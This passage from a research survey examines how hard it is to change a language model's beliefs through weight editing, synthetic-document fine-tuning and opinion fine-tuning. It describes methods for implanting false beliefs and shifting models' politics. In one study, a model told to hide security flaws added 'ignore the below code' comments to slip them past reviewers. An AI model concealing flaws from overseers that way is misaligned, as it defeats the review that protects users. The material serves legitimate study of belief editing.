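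Causal tracing suggested that models spread commonsense knowledge across many feed-forward and attention layers instead of concentrating it in a few. The paper therefore proposes a method called DEM, which chooses which feed-forward and attention layers to edit for each item. In GPT-J, edits succeeded 46% of the time with MEMIT, 57% with a later method called PMET, and 60% with DEM. The results for Llama 2 7B were similar.

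MEMIT's 46% on CKEBench is far below its 99% on CounterFact in the same model, but the gap does not show that commonsense beliefs are harder to edit than facts. On CounterFact, the model only had to give a short new answer a higher probability than the old one. On CKEBench, it had to write an answer averaging 16 tokens, and GPT-4 judged how closely it matched the target. CKEBench's target answers are also ordinary common sense, so a failed edit does not show that an everyday belief is hard to replace with its denial.

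The evidence that everyday knowledge depends on attention layers is also mixed, and tracing again imperfectly predicted where edits would work. DEM's success rate fell by less than 2 points when it edited only the feed-forward layers, but fell to 19% when it edited only the attention layers.

Reddy and Kuo (2025), in *CaseEdit*, came closer to overturning everyday beliefs. They made 900 edits that give household objects unusual uses, properties or locations. For example, a butter knife becomes a tool for tightening screws, and a pillow kept in the freezer becomes cold and soothing. After making 50 such edits to a small Llama model, they asked it multiple-choice questions about the objects. The model chose the new answer 93% of the time with AlphaEdit, 90% with MEMIT and 88% with ROME.

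These edits worked well, but they were an easy test. People do use butter knives as screwdrivers, and some of the questions were about "my butter knife", which could easily differ from most. Besides the edited answer, the options were the usual answer and three unrelated ones. Reddy and Kuo consider the results comparable to those for factual edits, but they did not run the same test on a matched set of facts. Edits that made the knife float when dropped would have been more informative.

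### A cat as a plant

Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, who introduced the measure of prior plausibility, ran the weight-editing study that comes closest to comparing kinds of belief. They built a dataset called HierarchyData from 99 chains of categories, such as British Shorthair, cat and animal. Each chain provided two facts to edit. In this example, the lower-level fact was that British Shorthairs are cats, which they changed to dogs, and the higher-level fact was that cats are animals, which they changed to plants.

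Ge and colleagues edited GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J using single-layer fine-tuning, low-rank adapters, ROME and MEMIT. They measured how implausible each new claim was before the edit and how improbable it still was afterwards. They made the same measurements for 2,000 facts from CounterFact.

All three models gave the higher-level claims lower plausibility on average (*p* = 0.007 for GPT-2 Large, 0.006 for GPT-2 XL and 0.0000013 for GPT-J). The table shows how strongly a claim's implausibility correlated with its improbability after the edit. The last column gives the *p*-value for the hypothesis that higher-level facts were harder to edit. A value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence that they were.

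| Model | Method | Correlation, CounterFact | Correlation, HierarchyData | *p*, higher level harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Fine-tuning | 0.482 | 0.893 | 0.970 |
| GPT-2 Large | Low-rank adapter | 0.236 | 0.886 | 0.989 |
| GPT-2 Large | ROME | 0.288 | 0.167 | 0.113 |
| GPT-2 Large | MEMIT | 0.640 | 0.575 | 0.000000034 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 0.158 | 0.860 | 0.972 |
| GPT-2 XL | Low-rank adapter | 0.324 | 0.856 | 0.958 |
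| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 0.259 | 0.148 | 0.029 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 0.486 | 0.381 | 0.0000081 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 0.204 | 0.454 | 0.865 |
| GPT-J | Low-rank adapter | 0.203 | 0.755 | 0.770 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 0.062 | 0.078 | 0.317 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 0.076 | −0.019 | 0.976 |

Every correlation is statistically significant except those for ROME and MEMIT on GPT-J with HierarchyData, but with 2,000 facts, even a tiny correlation is significant. On CounterFact, the share of the variation that the correlation accounts for (its square) ranges from 41% for MEMIT on GPT-2 Large to 0.4% for ROME on GPT-J. Some of the relationship may come from the words themselves, because a rare or long word tends to be improbable both before and after an edit.

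Higher-level facts were harder to edit with MEMIT on both GPT-2 models and with ROME on GPT-2 XL. The ROME result is weak, since one or two tests in twelve could easily come out this way by chance. The MEMIT results are much stronger, and the implausibility of the replacement facts probably does not fully explain them. On the same 198 facts, the two levels differed much more clearly in how hard they were to edit than in how plausible their replacements were.

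With fine-tuning and low-rank adapters, the higher-level facts were not harder to edit and may even have been easier. Ge and colleagues describe testing only whether the lower-level facts were easier, and in a one-sided test like this, a *p*-value close to 1 means that the difference ran the other way. For both methods on the GPT-2 models, the opposite test would have given *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05. Implausibility strongly predicted difficulty with these methods, so the higher-level facts, whose replacements were less plausible, should have been harder to edit. The same facts thus seem harder to edit with MEMIT than their plausibility predicts, and easier with fine-tuning, which favours the hypothesis that the ordering depends on the method.

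Two features of the methods may have contributed. The key for "cat" may resemble the keys of many other subjects more than the key for "British Shorthair" does, and MEMIT would then give "cat" a smaller share of the change. Ge and colleagues did not measure this, and it would not explain why the effect was absent in GPT-J. ROME also penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "a cat is a", and the settings for MEMIT in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) include a similar penalty. The penalty makes sense when an edit moves a landmark, but it works against an edit that turns cats into plants.

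### Abstract or everyday?

Ge and colleagues call the higher-level facts more abstract and conclude that abstract knowledge is harder to edit. But the more abstract fact can also be the everyday belief. Most children know that a cat is an animal, while knowing what a British Shorthair is takes more specialized knowledge that many adults lack. The MEMIT results could therefore be evidence either that everyday beliefs are harder to edit or that general principles are.

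Another complication is that the higher-level edits made a bigger change, since a cat is much more like a dog than like a plant. Editing a model to classify a British Shorthair as a plant would show how much this matters. To separate familiarity from abstraction, one could compare "a cat is a kind of animal" with "a felid is a kind of carnivoran", a fact that is also about broad categories but that few people know.

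Ripa and Davies found some evidence that abstraction alone makes little difference to editing. They edited judgments about broad actions, such as keeping promises, and about specific ones, such as keeping a promise to a friend under difficult circumstances. With ROME, the new judgment carried over to reworded actions 30% of the time for broad actions and 27% for specific ones. With low-rank adapters, the figures were 82% and 86%. However, they did not test MEMIT, the only method for which Ge and colleagues found a strong effect.

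Ge and colleagues suggest that editing a general fact is harder because the edit should also change the more specific facts that depend on it. For example, editing a model to say that cats are plants should also make it say that British Shorthairs are plants. This is close to Quine's view that a belief is firm when many others depend on it. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that editing methods usually leave the dependent facts unchanged, so it is unclear why having more of them would make the edit itself harder.

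A follow-up with the same dataset suggests that some resistance to editing has little to do with the belief itself. *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024) compared the half of a model's connections most involved in recalling these category facts with the other half. The first half was harder to edit, which the paper likens to confirmation bias in people. But the half most involved in an unrelated grammar task was also harder to edit than its counterpart.

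### The old belief or the new claim

Ge and colleagues found no significant relationship between how sure a model was of a fact and how hard that fact was to replace, though one would expect surer facts to be harder to replace if entrenchment protected a model's beliefs. On this evidence, "a cat is a plant" is hard to insert because it is an odd thing to say, and the model's confidence that cats are animals doesn't make it harder.

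That conclusion may be too strong. Ge and colleagues base the missing relationship on early attempts and give no figures for it. The probability of a single word is also a poor measure of belief when several words could complete the sentence well. A model with a firm belief about cats might split its probability among "animal", "pet" and "mammal", which would make the belief look weaker than it is. This problem is probably worse for everyday beliefs than for facts with one standard answer, such as the capital of France.

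Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) cites results for Doc-to-LoRA, a method that turns a document into a low-rank adapter. Its accuracy on facts that contradict the model's earlier training fell from 68% to 16% as the model's prior belief in the old fact grew stronger. The new claim's implausibility could still explain this drop, because a model that gives 99% of its probability to one answer has only 1% left for all the others. To separate this from the effect of the old belief's strength, an experimenter would have to hold the new claim's probability at, say, 1% and compare old beliefs to which the model assigns 30% and 90%.

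*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, by Cheng and colleagues, looked through examples of edits that later fine-tuning had erased and found that the new answers tended to be uncommon words. The model also did not always return to its original answer. In one case, an edit had changed "Paris" to "Philadelphia", but after fine-tuning the model said "London". If the old belief had overridden the edit, the model should have said "Paris" again. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that an edit can fail because the new answer is weak, even when the old belief is not especially strong.

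## Experiments that train models on false documents

Weight editing needs a specific subject, such as the Space Needle, and the belief that unsupported things fall does not have one. Training on false documents avoids this problem because the documents can describe a whole world in which dropped cups rise. A model trained on enough of them might come to expect cups to rise, but nobody seems to have published that experiment. Researchers have instead trained models on documents describing worlds in which cakes bake at 450°F, gravity follows an inverse-cube law, or arithmetic gives different answers in different places.

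### Writing a false world

Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, set out the procedure that later experiments follow. They adapted it from two earlier studies of AI safety. It has five steps before any training takes place:

1. The researchers prepare a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, and a matching description of the real world.
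2. They reduce the false description to a list of key facts.
3. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, and thinks of specific examples of each kind.
4. The model writes several documents for each example.
5. It criticises each document and rewrites it to be more realistic and consistent.

Wang and colleagues at first reported that the rewriting made a large difference. Two months later they found a bug that had kept the description of the false world from the model writing the first drafts, so its drafts sometimes contradicted that world. After they fixed the bug, rewriting helped only modestly.

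The description also has to cover the claim's consequences. If the claim is that gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for example, a reader might wonder whether the year is still the same length. Documents that gave different answers would make each other less believable.

Slocum and colleagues usually trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens per claim, which cost about $80 to generate. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short tag at the start of each false document. The training then minimised

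loss = −Σ log *p*(token | tag and earlier tokens)

where the sum covers the tokens of the document but not the tag. The model therefore learns to predict the false documents when it sees the tag, and has less reason to bring up their subject elsewhere. Without these precautions, a model trained on a false history of the drug Relyvrio could mention the drug in advice about careers in healthcare policy.

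Making the documents consistent and having them state the claim plainly helped a great deal, while making them realistic helped little. Varying the documents had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly improved its answers to questions that involved the claim only indirectly. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, which describes a later use of the same procedure with Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommends generating about five documents first, checking them for mistakes and correcting the description before generating more.

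Slocum and colleagues varied the documents' apparent authority by rewriting them to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. The models believed the claims about equally in each case. This counts somewhat against applying Sperber's distinction to models, because famous names should have helped if a model's belief in a scientific claim depended on who vouched for it. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

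### Tests of use, challenge and internal activity

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on 24 false claims, one at a time. They sorted the claims into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | What the claim contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
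| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a recent event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialised knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic scientific or historical knowledge |

To test whether a model used a claim, the researchers gave it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and asked about the claim's consequences without mentioning the claim. A question about safety rules in bakery kitchens could show whether the model expected hotter ovens. They also asked for rough estimates that depended on the claim only indirectly. The cost of maintaining a bakery's equipment, for instance, depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run.

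The researchers challenged the models in three ways. They told the models that they had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They asked them to find the errors in a text that asserted the claim. They also had them debate Claude 4 Sonnet for four turns, in which Sonnet pointed out contradictions and argued for the truth.

For the internal tests, they used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes a statement). If *a* is the list of activations, the probe estimates

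*p*(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*a* + *b*))

where training chooses *w* and *b* to separate statements already known to be true from statements known to be false. A total of 2 in the inner bracket gives a probability of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 general-knowledge statements. They counted an implanted belief as successful only if the probe rated the false claim as true and its real counterpart as false.

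### Prompting, AlphaEdit and documents compared

| Method | Uses the claim in tasks and reasoning | Keeps the claim under challenge | Passes the truth probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Usually, though less for egregious claims | Often gives it up | Usually, except for egregious claims |
| AlphaEdit | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on documents | Usually, though less for egregious claims | Usually, except for some egregious claims | Usually, except for egregious claims |

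Prompting did well until someone questioned the claim. Slocum and colleagues had Claude write 20 persuasive prompts for each claim and used the best one, so this was a strong version of the method. Telling the model to pretend that the claim was true also worked on direct questions, but it failed when they told the model to examine its own reasoning.

AlphaEdit did poorly partly because the task does not suit it. It edits single associations, so the researchers had to cut each description into separate sentences, such as one that changed the best temperature for a cake from 350°F to 450°F. Some sentences did not fit the format. Shortening a sentence about the Kansas abortion vote to "the amendment passed" left the model unable to connect it to the rest of the story, while a longer version interfered with the edit. Increasing the number of rewordings per sentence from 2 to 100 did not consistently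 improve the results.

Models trained on false documents were hard to argue out of most claims, and some tried to persuade their opponent of them. Longer reasoning also did little to correct the models. Slocum and colleagues trained the reasoning model Qwen3-32B on six claims and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. It switched between the true and false answers while reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones.

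They then made the internal test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims they had not implanted, and trained a probe on 59 of these 60 to classify the one left out. The probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed all the events after the cutoff and three of the five events before it, so only the most plausible claims passed as real knowledge.

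A probe can succeed without detecting disbelief. The false documents used words such as "surprising" and "unconventional" much more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style. The implanted true claims help control for this, but they would not control for a style found only in documents about strange claims. The probe's success with egregious claims is therefore better evidence that the model stores them differently than that it disbelieves them.

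### Why egregious claims stay brittle

Slocum and colleagues' Llama model solved physics problems with the inverse-cube law and then called the law false in a critique. Claude 3.5 Haiku also used the law to solve a problem after Wang and colleagues trained it on the law. But when they showed it descriptions of a world where the law holds and one where it doesn't, and asked which was more likely to be real, it rejected the law.

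One explanation is that these tasks draw on different amounts of the model's knowledge. To calculate how the force changes when a distance doubles, the model may only need the inverse-cube formula from the documents, which gives an eighth of the original force instead of the quarter given by the inverse-square law. Judging the law itself draws on much more, including the many training texts in which planets keep to their orbits. Under an inverse-cube law, a slight disturbance would send a planet spiralling into its star or off into space. On this explanation, the model returns to the inverse-square law because so much of its other knowledge depends on it. This is close to Quine's account, which Kim and Thorne tested more directly in their own fine-tuning experiment.

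The wording of the tests may also contribute. Asking a model to find what is false in a text implies that something is false, and the inverse-cube law is an obvious candidate. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because models usually failed to find the falsehood when the implanted claim was more plausible.

Other results suggest that models believe egregious claims less when something draws attention to whether those claims are true. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. They also tried a notice that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference to belief in other claims, even though the model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. Repeating an egregious claim in the prompt of a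 model already trained on it also weakened the model's belief, although one would expect a reminder to strengthen it.

A model can also learn to assert a claim without believing it. In another version of the experiment, the training chats began with a statement that the claim was false and an instruction to pretend otherwise. Once the researchers removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the claim, whatever its grade. They argue that ordinary document training has a deeper effect than pretending, because models trained that way keep their answers under scrutiny and pretending models do not. The argument works for most of the claims but is weaker for egregious ones, which models trained on documents often give up under scrutiny too. A model that solves problems with inverse-cube gravity may be partly pretending.

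The same split occurred with a claim about people. Wang and colleagues trained a model to believe that human reviewers always skip code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". When a prompt told the model to hide security flaws in its code, it sometimes added such comments, presumably to conceal the flaws. But when asked to compare the claim with the truth, it almost never accepted the claim. A claim can evidently guide a model's actions even if the model rejects it when tested directly, whether the claim is about physics or programmers' habits.

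### How many documents a belief takes

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents about the same claim. The models usually came to believe the claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000 documents, they gave the false answer to most direct questions about the more plausible claims. More documents mainly helped with the egregious claims and with the test that set the false world beside the real one.

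The number of documents needed is perhaps the most direct measure of how strongly a belief resists training. However, Slocum and colleagues' experiment on this covered only six claims, according to the legend to their results. Two were about past events, two were subtle scientific falsehoods, and two were egregious falsehoods about baking cakes and ignoring code comments. None were about gravity or mathematics. The experiment supports the idea that implausible claims need more training, but it cannot show whether changing a theory takes more or less training than changing an everyday belief.

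Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. In another test, the researchers kept the amount of training constant but repeated a smaller set of documents. The more plausible claims did just as well with far fewer unique documents, but for the claim about code comments, belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 unique documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated ones. A comparison of everyday and theoretical beliefs would therefore have to match the variety of the documents as well as their number. That could be difficult, because it is easier to think of varied situations in which people drop things than ones in which someone calculates the force of gravity.

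### How well plausibility predicts success

Slocum and colleagues measured the plausibility of each of the 24 claims in two ways. Before training the model on false documents, they asked it to rate the claim from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), and they calculated the log-probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. They then correlated each measure with how strongly the model asserted the claim after training.

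| Test after training | Correlation with the model's rating | Correlation with log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 0.178 | 0.634 |
| Multiple choice between true and false | 0.137 | 0.388 |
| Choice between the two worlds | 0.575 | 0.572 |
| Questions after a warning about false training | 0.201 | 0.643 |
| Finding the errors in a text | 0.732 | 0.625 |

The figure's caption gives *r*² as near 0.6 for most tests using log-probability, which would mean that plausibility accounts for about 60% of the variation in success. But the panels label values near 0.6 as *r*, the correlation itself, which has to be squared to get the share of variation. If the panels are right, the shares are 40%, 15%, 33%, 41% and 39%. The caption and the panels seem to describe the same numbers, and one of them has the wrong label. Until someone recalculates the figures from the original data, it is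 safer to say that plausibility explains between a third and two thirds of the variation on most tests.

Whether plausibility explains 60% or 40% of the variation matters for the idea that everyday beliefs resist change only because their denials are implausible. Other factors have fairly little left to explain if the figure is 60%, but at 40% most of the variation comes from something else, such as the kind of belief, the quality of the documents or chance. The sample is also small, and with 24 claims an observed correlation of 0.6 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.81.

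The correlations may also exaggerate how much plausibility affects the difficulty of changing a belief, because they use the model's final answers, not how much those answers changed. The researchers had picked surprising real events from after the cutoff, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, so before this training, the model often already preferred the false version. Such a claim counts as a success even though the model's answer needed little change.

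The model's own rating was a poor predictor of its answers to open questions, but the best predictor of whether it would find the falsehood in a text. This fits the idea that criticizing a claim involves a different judgment from using it. For everyday beliefs, it would be worth collecting both the model's rating and the probability of the sentence, since the two can differ. "The cup rose" might be an improbable sentence that the model rates as conceivable, for example in a spacecraft, or a fairly common phrase that it rates as impossible for an ordinary cup.

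### Sorting the egregious claims by kind

Slocum and colleagues listed nine egregious claims by short names in the legend to another figure. Four are the claims about baking, code comments, gravity and mathematics. The names of the other five refer to the speed of bees, the shape of lightning, the Berlin Wall, a wall under water and an island in New Zealand. The researchers grouped the claims by how blatantly false they are, not by subject, so sorting them into everyday and theoretical claims is an interpretation of their data.

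| False claim | Kind of belief it contradicts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cakes need a 450°F oven and frozen butter | Practical, the nearest to everyday | Qwen3-32B still preferred 450°F after almost 1,000 tokens of reasoning |
| Reviewers always skip code after an "ignore" comment | Practical, about one profession | Llama accepted it on 80% of open questions, but Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never did in a direct comparison |
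| Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Established theory | Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku used it in physics problems but rejected it on examination |
| The results of mathematical expressions depend on location | Mathematical, usually taught | Two small Llama models came to represent it as probably true |

These results come from different models and tests, so they do not support a ranking. The cake claim seems more robust than the gravity claim, but this may be because a hotter oven is less absurd than a different law of gravity. Cooks disagree about baking temperatures in a way that physicists do not about the exponent in that law. Qwen's reasoning described 350°F as common advice before rejecting it.

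The claims are also hard to sort into everyday and theoretical. Baking temperatures are practical, but people learn them from recipes, and many adults could not name the right one. By contrast, nearly everyone assumes that three apples and two apples make five in any country. Spelke counts number among the systems of core knowledge, so the false mathematical claim contradicts a belief that may be more basic than any about baking, even if its documents use technical language.

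None of the nine appears to test the beliefs that matter most here. The remaining five names suggest particular facts about nature, history and geography rather than the assumption that hidden objects continue to exist. The code-comment claim is about human behaviour, but it fits the idea that people act on what they believe and want, since a reviewer who believed the code was irrelevant and wanted to save time would skip it. The nine include no contested opinions either, although *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes related training on political conversations.

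A more direct comparison comes from the smaller experiment that examined statements about school curricula after the discovery of a dwarf planet. It trained two sizes of Llama 3 on three of Wang and colleagues' egregious claims, and used a truth probe to estimate how strongly each model represented each claim as true before and after training.

| False claim | Documents | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
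|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice for baking cakes | 40,000 | 0.27 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.47 |
| Location-dependent mathematics | 80,000 | 0.68 to 0.89 | 0.40 to 0.94 |
| A new dwarf planet in 2024 | 60,000 | 0.94 to 0.99 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

The mathematical claim finished higher than the cake claim in both models, but it also started higher and had twice as many documents. Log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), partly adjust for the different starting points. In the smaller model, the log-odds rose by 2.4 for the cake claim and 1.3 for the mathematical claim. In the larger model, they rose by 2.2 for the cake claim and 3.2 for the mathematical claim. The order reversed between two models of the same family, so these figures don't support a stable difference between practical and theoretical beliefs.

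The starting values are another reason to doubt the probe. Before the smaller model was trained on any false documents, the probe gave a probability of 0.68 to the claim that mathematics depends on location, though the model's answers would presumably not have supported it. The claim that astronomers had discovered a dwarf planet started at 0.94. The label "egregious" fits that claim only loosely, since astronomers could easily have discovered one.

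### What happens to neighbouring beliefs

That experiment was mainly meant to test how a false claim affects related beliefs. For each claim, it used 20 statements that the claim would make more likely, 20 negations of such statements and 20 unrelated statements. With three claims and two models, this gave 360 measurements.

The probabilities of related statements tended to rise if they started low and fall if they started high. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank order, between starting probability and change averaged −0.67 for the supported statements and −0.39 for the negations. The statements with the most extreme starting probabilities therefore changed most, which seems at first to contradict Slocum and colleagues, who found that claims the model considered very improbable were harder to implant.

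The limits of the scale explain part of the pattern, because even random changes would tend to raise low values and lower high ones. Log-odds can also make small changes near 0 or 1 look large. Moving from 0.02 to 0.05 adds about 0.95 to the log-odds, but moving from 0.50 to 0.53 adds only 0.12.

But the unrelated statements showed no such pattern, so the training seems to have specifically affected the related ones. It did not always move them in the expected direction. In the larger model, the statements that the false claims should have supported fell slightly on average, by 0.02 for the cake claim and 0.06 for the dwarf-planet claim.

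The correlations also concern neighbouring statements, most of which the documents presumably never mentioned, whereas Slocum and colleagues measured belief in the trained claim itself. A model might need a lot of training to accept that dropped cups rise, but once it did, it could quickly lose confidence that nobody needs a net to catch them. Its high initial confidence would not prevent this, because the belief about nets depends on the belief that dropped cups fall. Gärdenfors and Makinson's ordering allows for this, since giving up a firm belief can remove the support for others.

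Training on false documents may also weaken a model's belief in unrelated truths. In the larger Llama model, the probe's average score for plainly true statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China, fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, depending on the false claim. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations did not lower the score, but training on mathematical reasoning lowered it to 0.80, so an abrupt change of subject may cause some of the drop. Sutradhar and Roger found a related problem in which models trained on a single false fact became much worse at telling real things from invented ones. An experiment that compares a model trained to deny that cups fall with one trained to deny the law of gravity should therefore also test unrelated beliefs, because general damage could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the belief under study.

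### One model for many false facts

Existing studies cover few claims partly because training a separate model for each one is slow. In November 2026, Sutradhar and Roger reported training a single copy of Qwen3-8B instead, using documents covering up to 10,000 false facts. Before each document, they placed a prompt stating its fact. They hoped the model would then treat any new fact stated in the same part of the prompt as something it already knew.

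An answer counted as belief only if it followed the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in the model's reasoning. On simple questions about facts left out of training, the original model's answers met this standard 9% of the time. The rate was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, a gain of about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts. However, the same generator wrote both the training facts and the test facts, and the rate was lower on false facts from two public collections.

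Sutradhar and Roger compared this model with 25 others, each trained in the usual way on 10,000 documents about one fact. They used the same four grades as Slocum and colleagues. On questions about consequences and rough estimates, the single model did nearly as well as the 25 others for egregious claims, subtle claims and events before the cutoff. It did worse when a user questioned its answer or said that authoritative sources disagreed, and egregious claims remained a weak point.

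The method also did poorly on events after the training cutoff, although these contradict nothing the model has learned. Sutradhar and Roger think the model attributed these events to the prompt because it had learned nothing else about them. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, such events were among the easiest claims to implant. The order of difficulty therefore depends partly on the method, even when the plausibility grades stay the same.

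They also used a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of the network into the words it most strongly promotes. They gave the original model a false fact in its prompt and had it process the new model's answers, which treated the fact as true. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were prominent in the lens's output. These words were much less prominent for the new model, and for an individually trained model answering about the false fact it was trained on. This is encouraging evidence of belief, but the test is less demanding than Slocum and colleagues' harder probe, which searched for any consistent difference between implanted falsehoods and truths.

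Further training that rewarded the model for not citing its prompt raised the belief rate again. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that this training also made the result harder to interpret, because the reward was almost the same as the test. A model could learn to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before.

Comparing everyday and theoretical beliefs would take much less compute with a model of this kind. An experimenter could write several hundred false claims of each kind, match them for prior plausibility, and test them all without another training run. The main obstacle is that the method begins with a prompt, and the model is least likely to maintain a claim when someone challenges it. It would be sensible to check a few matched pairs by training on documents in the usual way, for example pairing "people put on coats to cool down" with an equally implausible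 denial of a scientific belief.

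## Experiments that train models on opinions and values

Training a language model on a hundred short answers can shift its politics, whereas Slocum and colleagues typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents to implant a false fact. Opinions could be less entrenched than factual beliefs, or the difference could come from the methods. Researchers usually train opinions through conversations, not documents, and they measure which side a model takes, which may differ from what it believes.

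### A hundred examples

An early experiment of this kind is by Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They collected about 6,000 requests for opinions on six topics, including immigration, race and guns, and had GPT-4 answer each one from the left and from the right. They then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 of these answers at a time, all on one topic and from one side. Afterwards they asked each model about all six topics and had GPT-4 label the replies. A model's score was

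*S* = share of right-leaning replies − share of left-leaning replies

which runs from −1 to 1.

Both models initially leaned left. After fine-tuning, their answers shifted towards the political side of the training examples, even on topics those examples didn't cover. GPT-3.5, for instance, gave strongly right-leaning answers about science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Some of the rightward shifts were close to 2, the largest possible.

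Smaller sets also worked. Training Llama 2 on 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality brought its scores on race and the economy close to −1, and 100 right-leaning answers moved them well to the right. Llama 2 started out roughly neutral on immigration, and 100 left-leaning answers took that score to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning ones had almost no effect. So a model without a clear position on a topic can still be hard to push in one direction.

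The score is an incomplete measure of resistance. A model that always gives neutral replies scores 0, and so does one that leans left half the time and right the other half, although the second already produces both views. The starting score also limits how far a model can shift. A model at −0.8 can move 1.8 points to the right but only 0.2 to the left, so a bigger rightward shift does not mean that its left-leaning opinions were weak.

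Later work extended the finding to finer differences of opinion. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained three models on positions ranging from progressive left to conservative right. Fine-tuning made the models much better at expressing these positions, while explicit prompts helped only a little.

*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) describes fine-tuning a model on text it had written from a Republican or a Democratic viewpoint. Fine-tuning on the Republican text changed the model's default political views, and it still did well on general benchmarks. Because the model had written the text, it is unlikely to have learned new facts or arguments from it. The training seems to have changed which familiar view the model gave when the prompt didn't specify one.

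### Politics from economics, music and sport

Training examples can shift a model's political leaning without being openly partisan. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with answers in dry academic prose. One set of answers favoured free markets and another leaned left. A language model then judged the fine-tuned models' replies on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. On average, the replies moved 0.19 to the right or 0.17 to the left. Training on answers to 62 practical business questions produced about three quarters of this effect, and training on 50 pieces of workplace advice that stressed structural discrimination produced 90% of the leftward effect.

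The original model gave no extreme answers to open questions about what it thought of various groups of people. The model trained on free-market economics gave extreme answers 28% of the time, and a model trained on 100 answers from a conservative country-music fan gave them 51% of the time.

The average effects are smaller. On OpinionQA, a set of survey questions scored without a judge, the partisan score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training. The much smaller Gemma 3 12B shifted by 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary training data, the right-leaning version of GPT-4.1 kept a significant shift in only two of the ten subjects, while the left-leaning version kept one in all ten.

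Part of the effect may come from associations between words. The right-leaning models also tended to choose a right turn at a fork in the road and clockwise stirring, while the left-leaning ones tended to choose left and counterclockwise, though these choices aren't political. The models showed no such shift between east and west, and Graham and colleagues suspect that the effect on turning and stirring is shallow.

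*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that could explain why training on one political topic changes answers about others. It fine-tuned four models on six topics and identified the neurons whose activity changed most, separating those specific to one topic from "general political neurons" common to several. If guns and immigration share neurons, training on one could easily change answers about the other. But a shared neuron could represent a political outlook or merely a partisan way of speaking.

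Fine-tuning sometimes shifts a model's political opinions without moving them consistently left or right. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team, one using 99 teams from the American South and the other using 98 from coastal states. Both copies moved away from the original model in similar ways, although Terry had expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. They supported gun rights more than the original did, but they also supported abortion.

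Before this training, the model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty. Afterwards, both copies occasionally rated it 1. When asked to explain the 1, the Southern copy sometimes defended it and sometimes said it should have been a 9. Unrelated training can evidently make a near-certain answer unstable. Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to express opinions at all, since the original usually denied having any. Many explanations were also incoherent, so some of the new opinions may be noise.

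Whether training appears to change a model's opinions can depend as much on a question's format as on its subject. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained a model to choose the letters of multiple-choice survey answers in the same proportions as people do. The improvement carried over to nearly all the other survey topics, but the answers the model wrote in its own words did not discernibly change.

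### Conversations and documents

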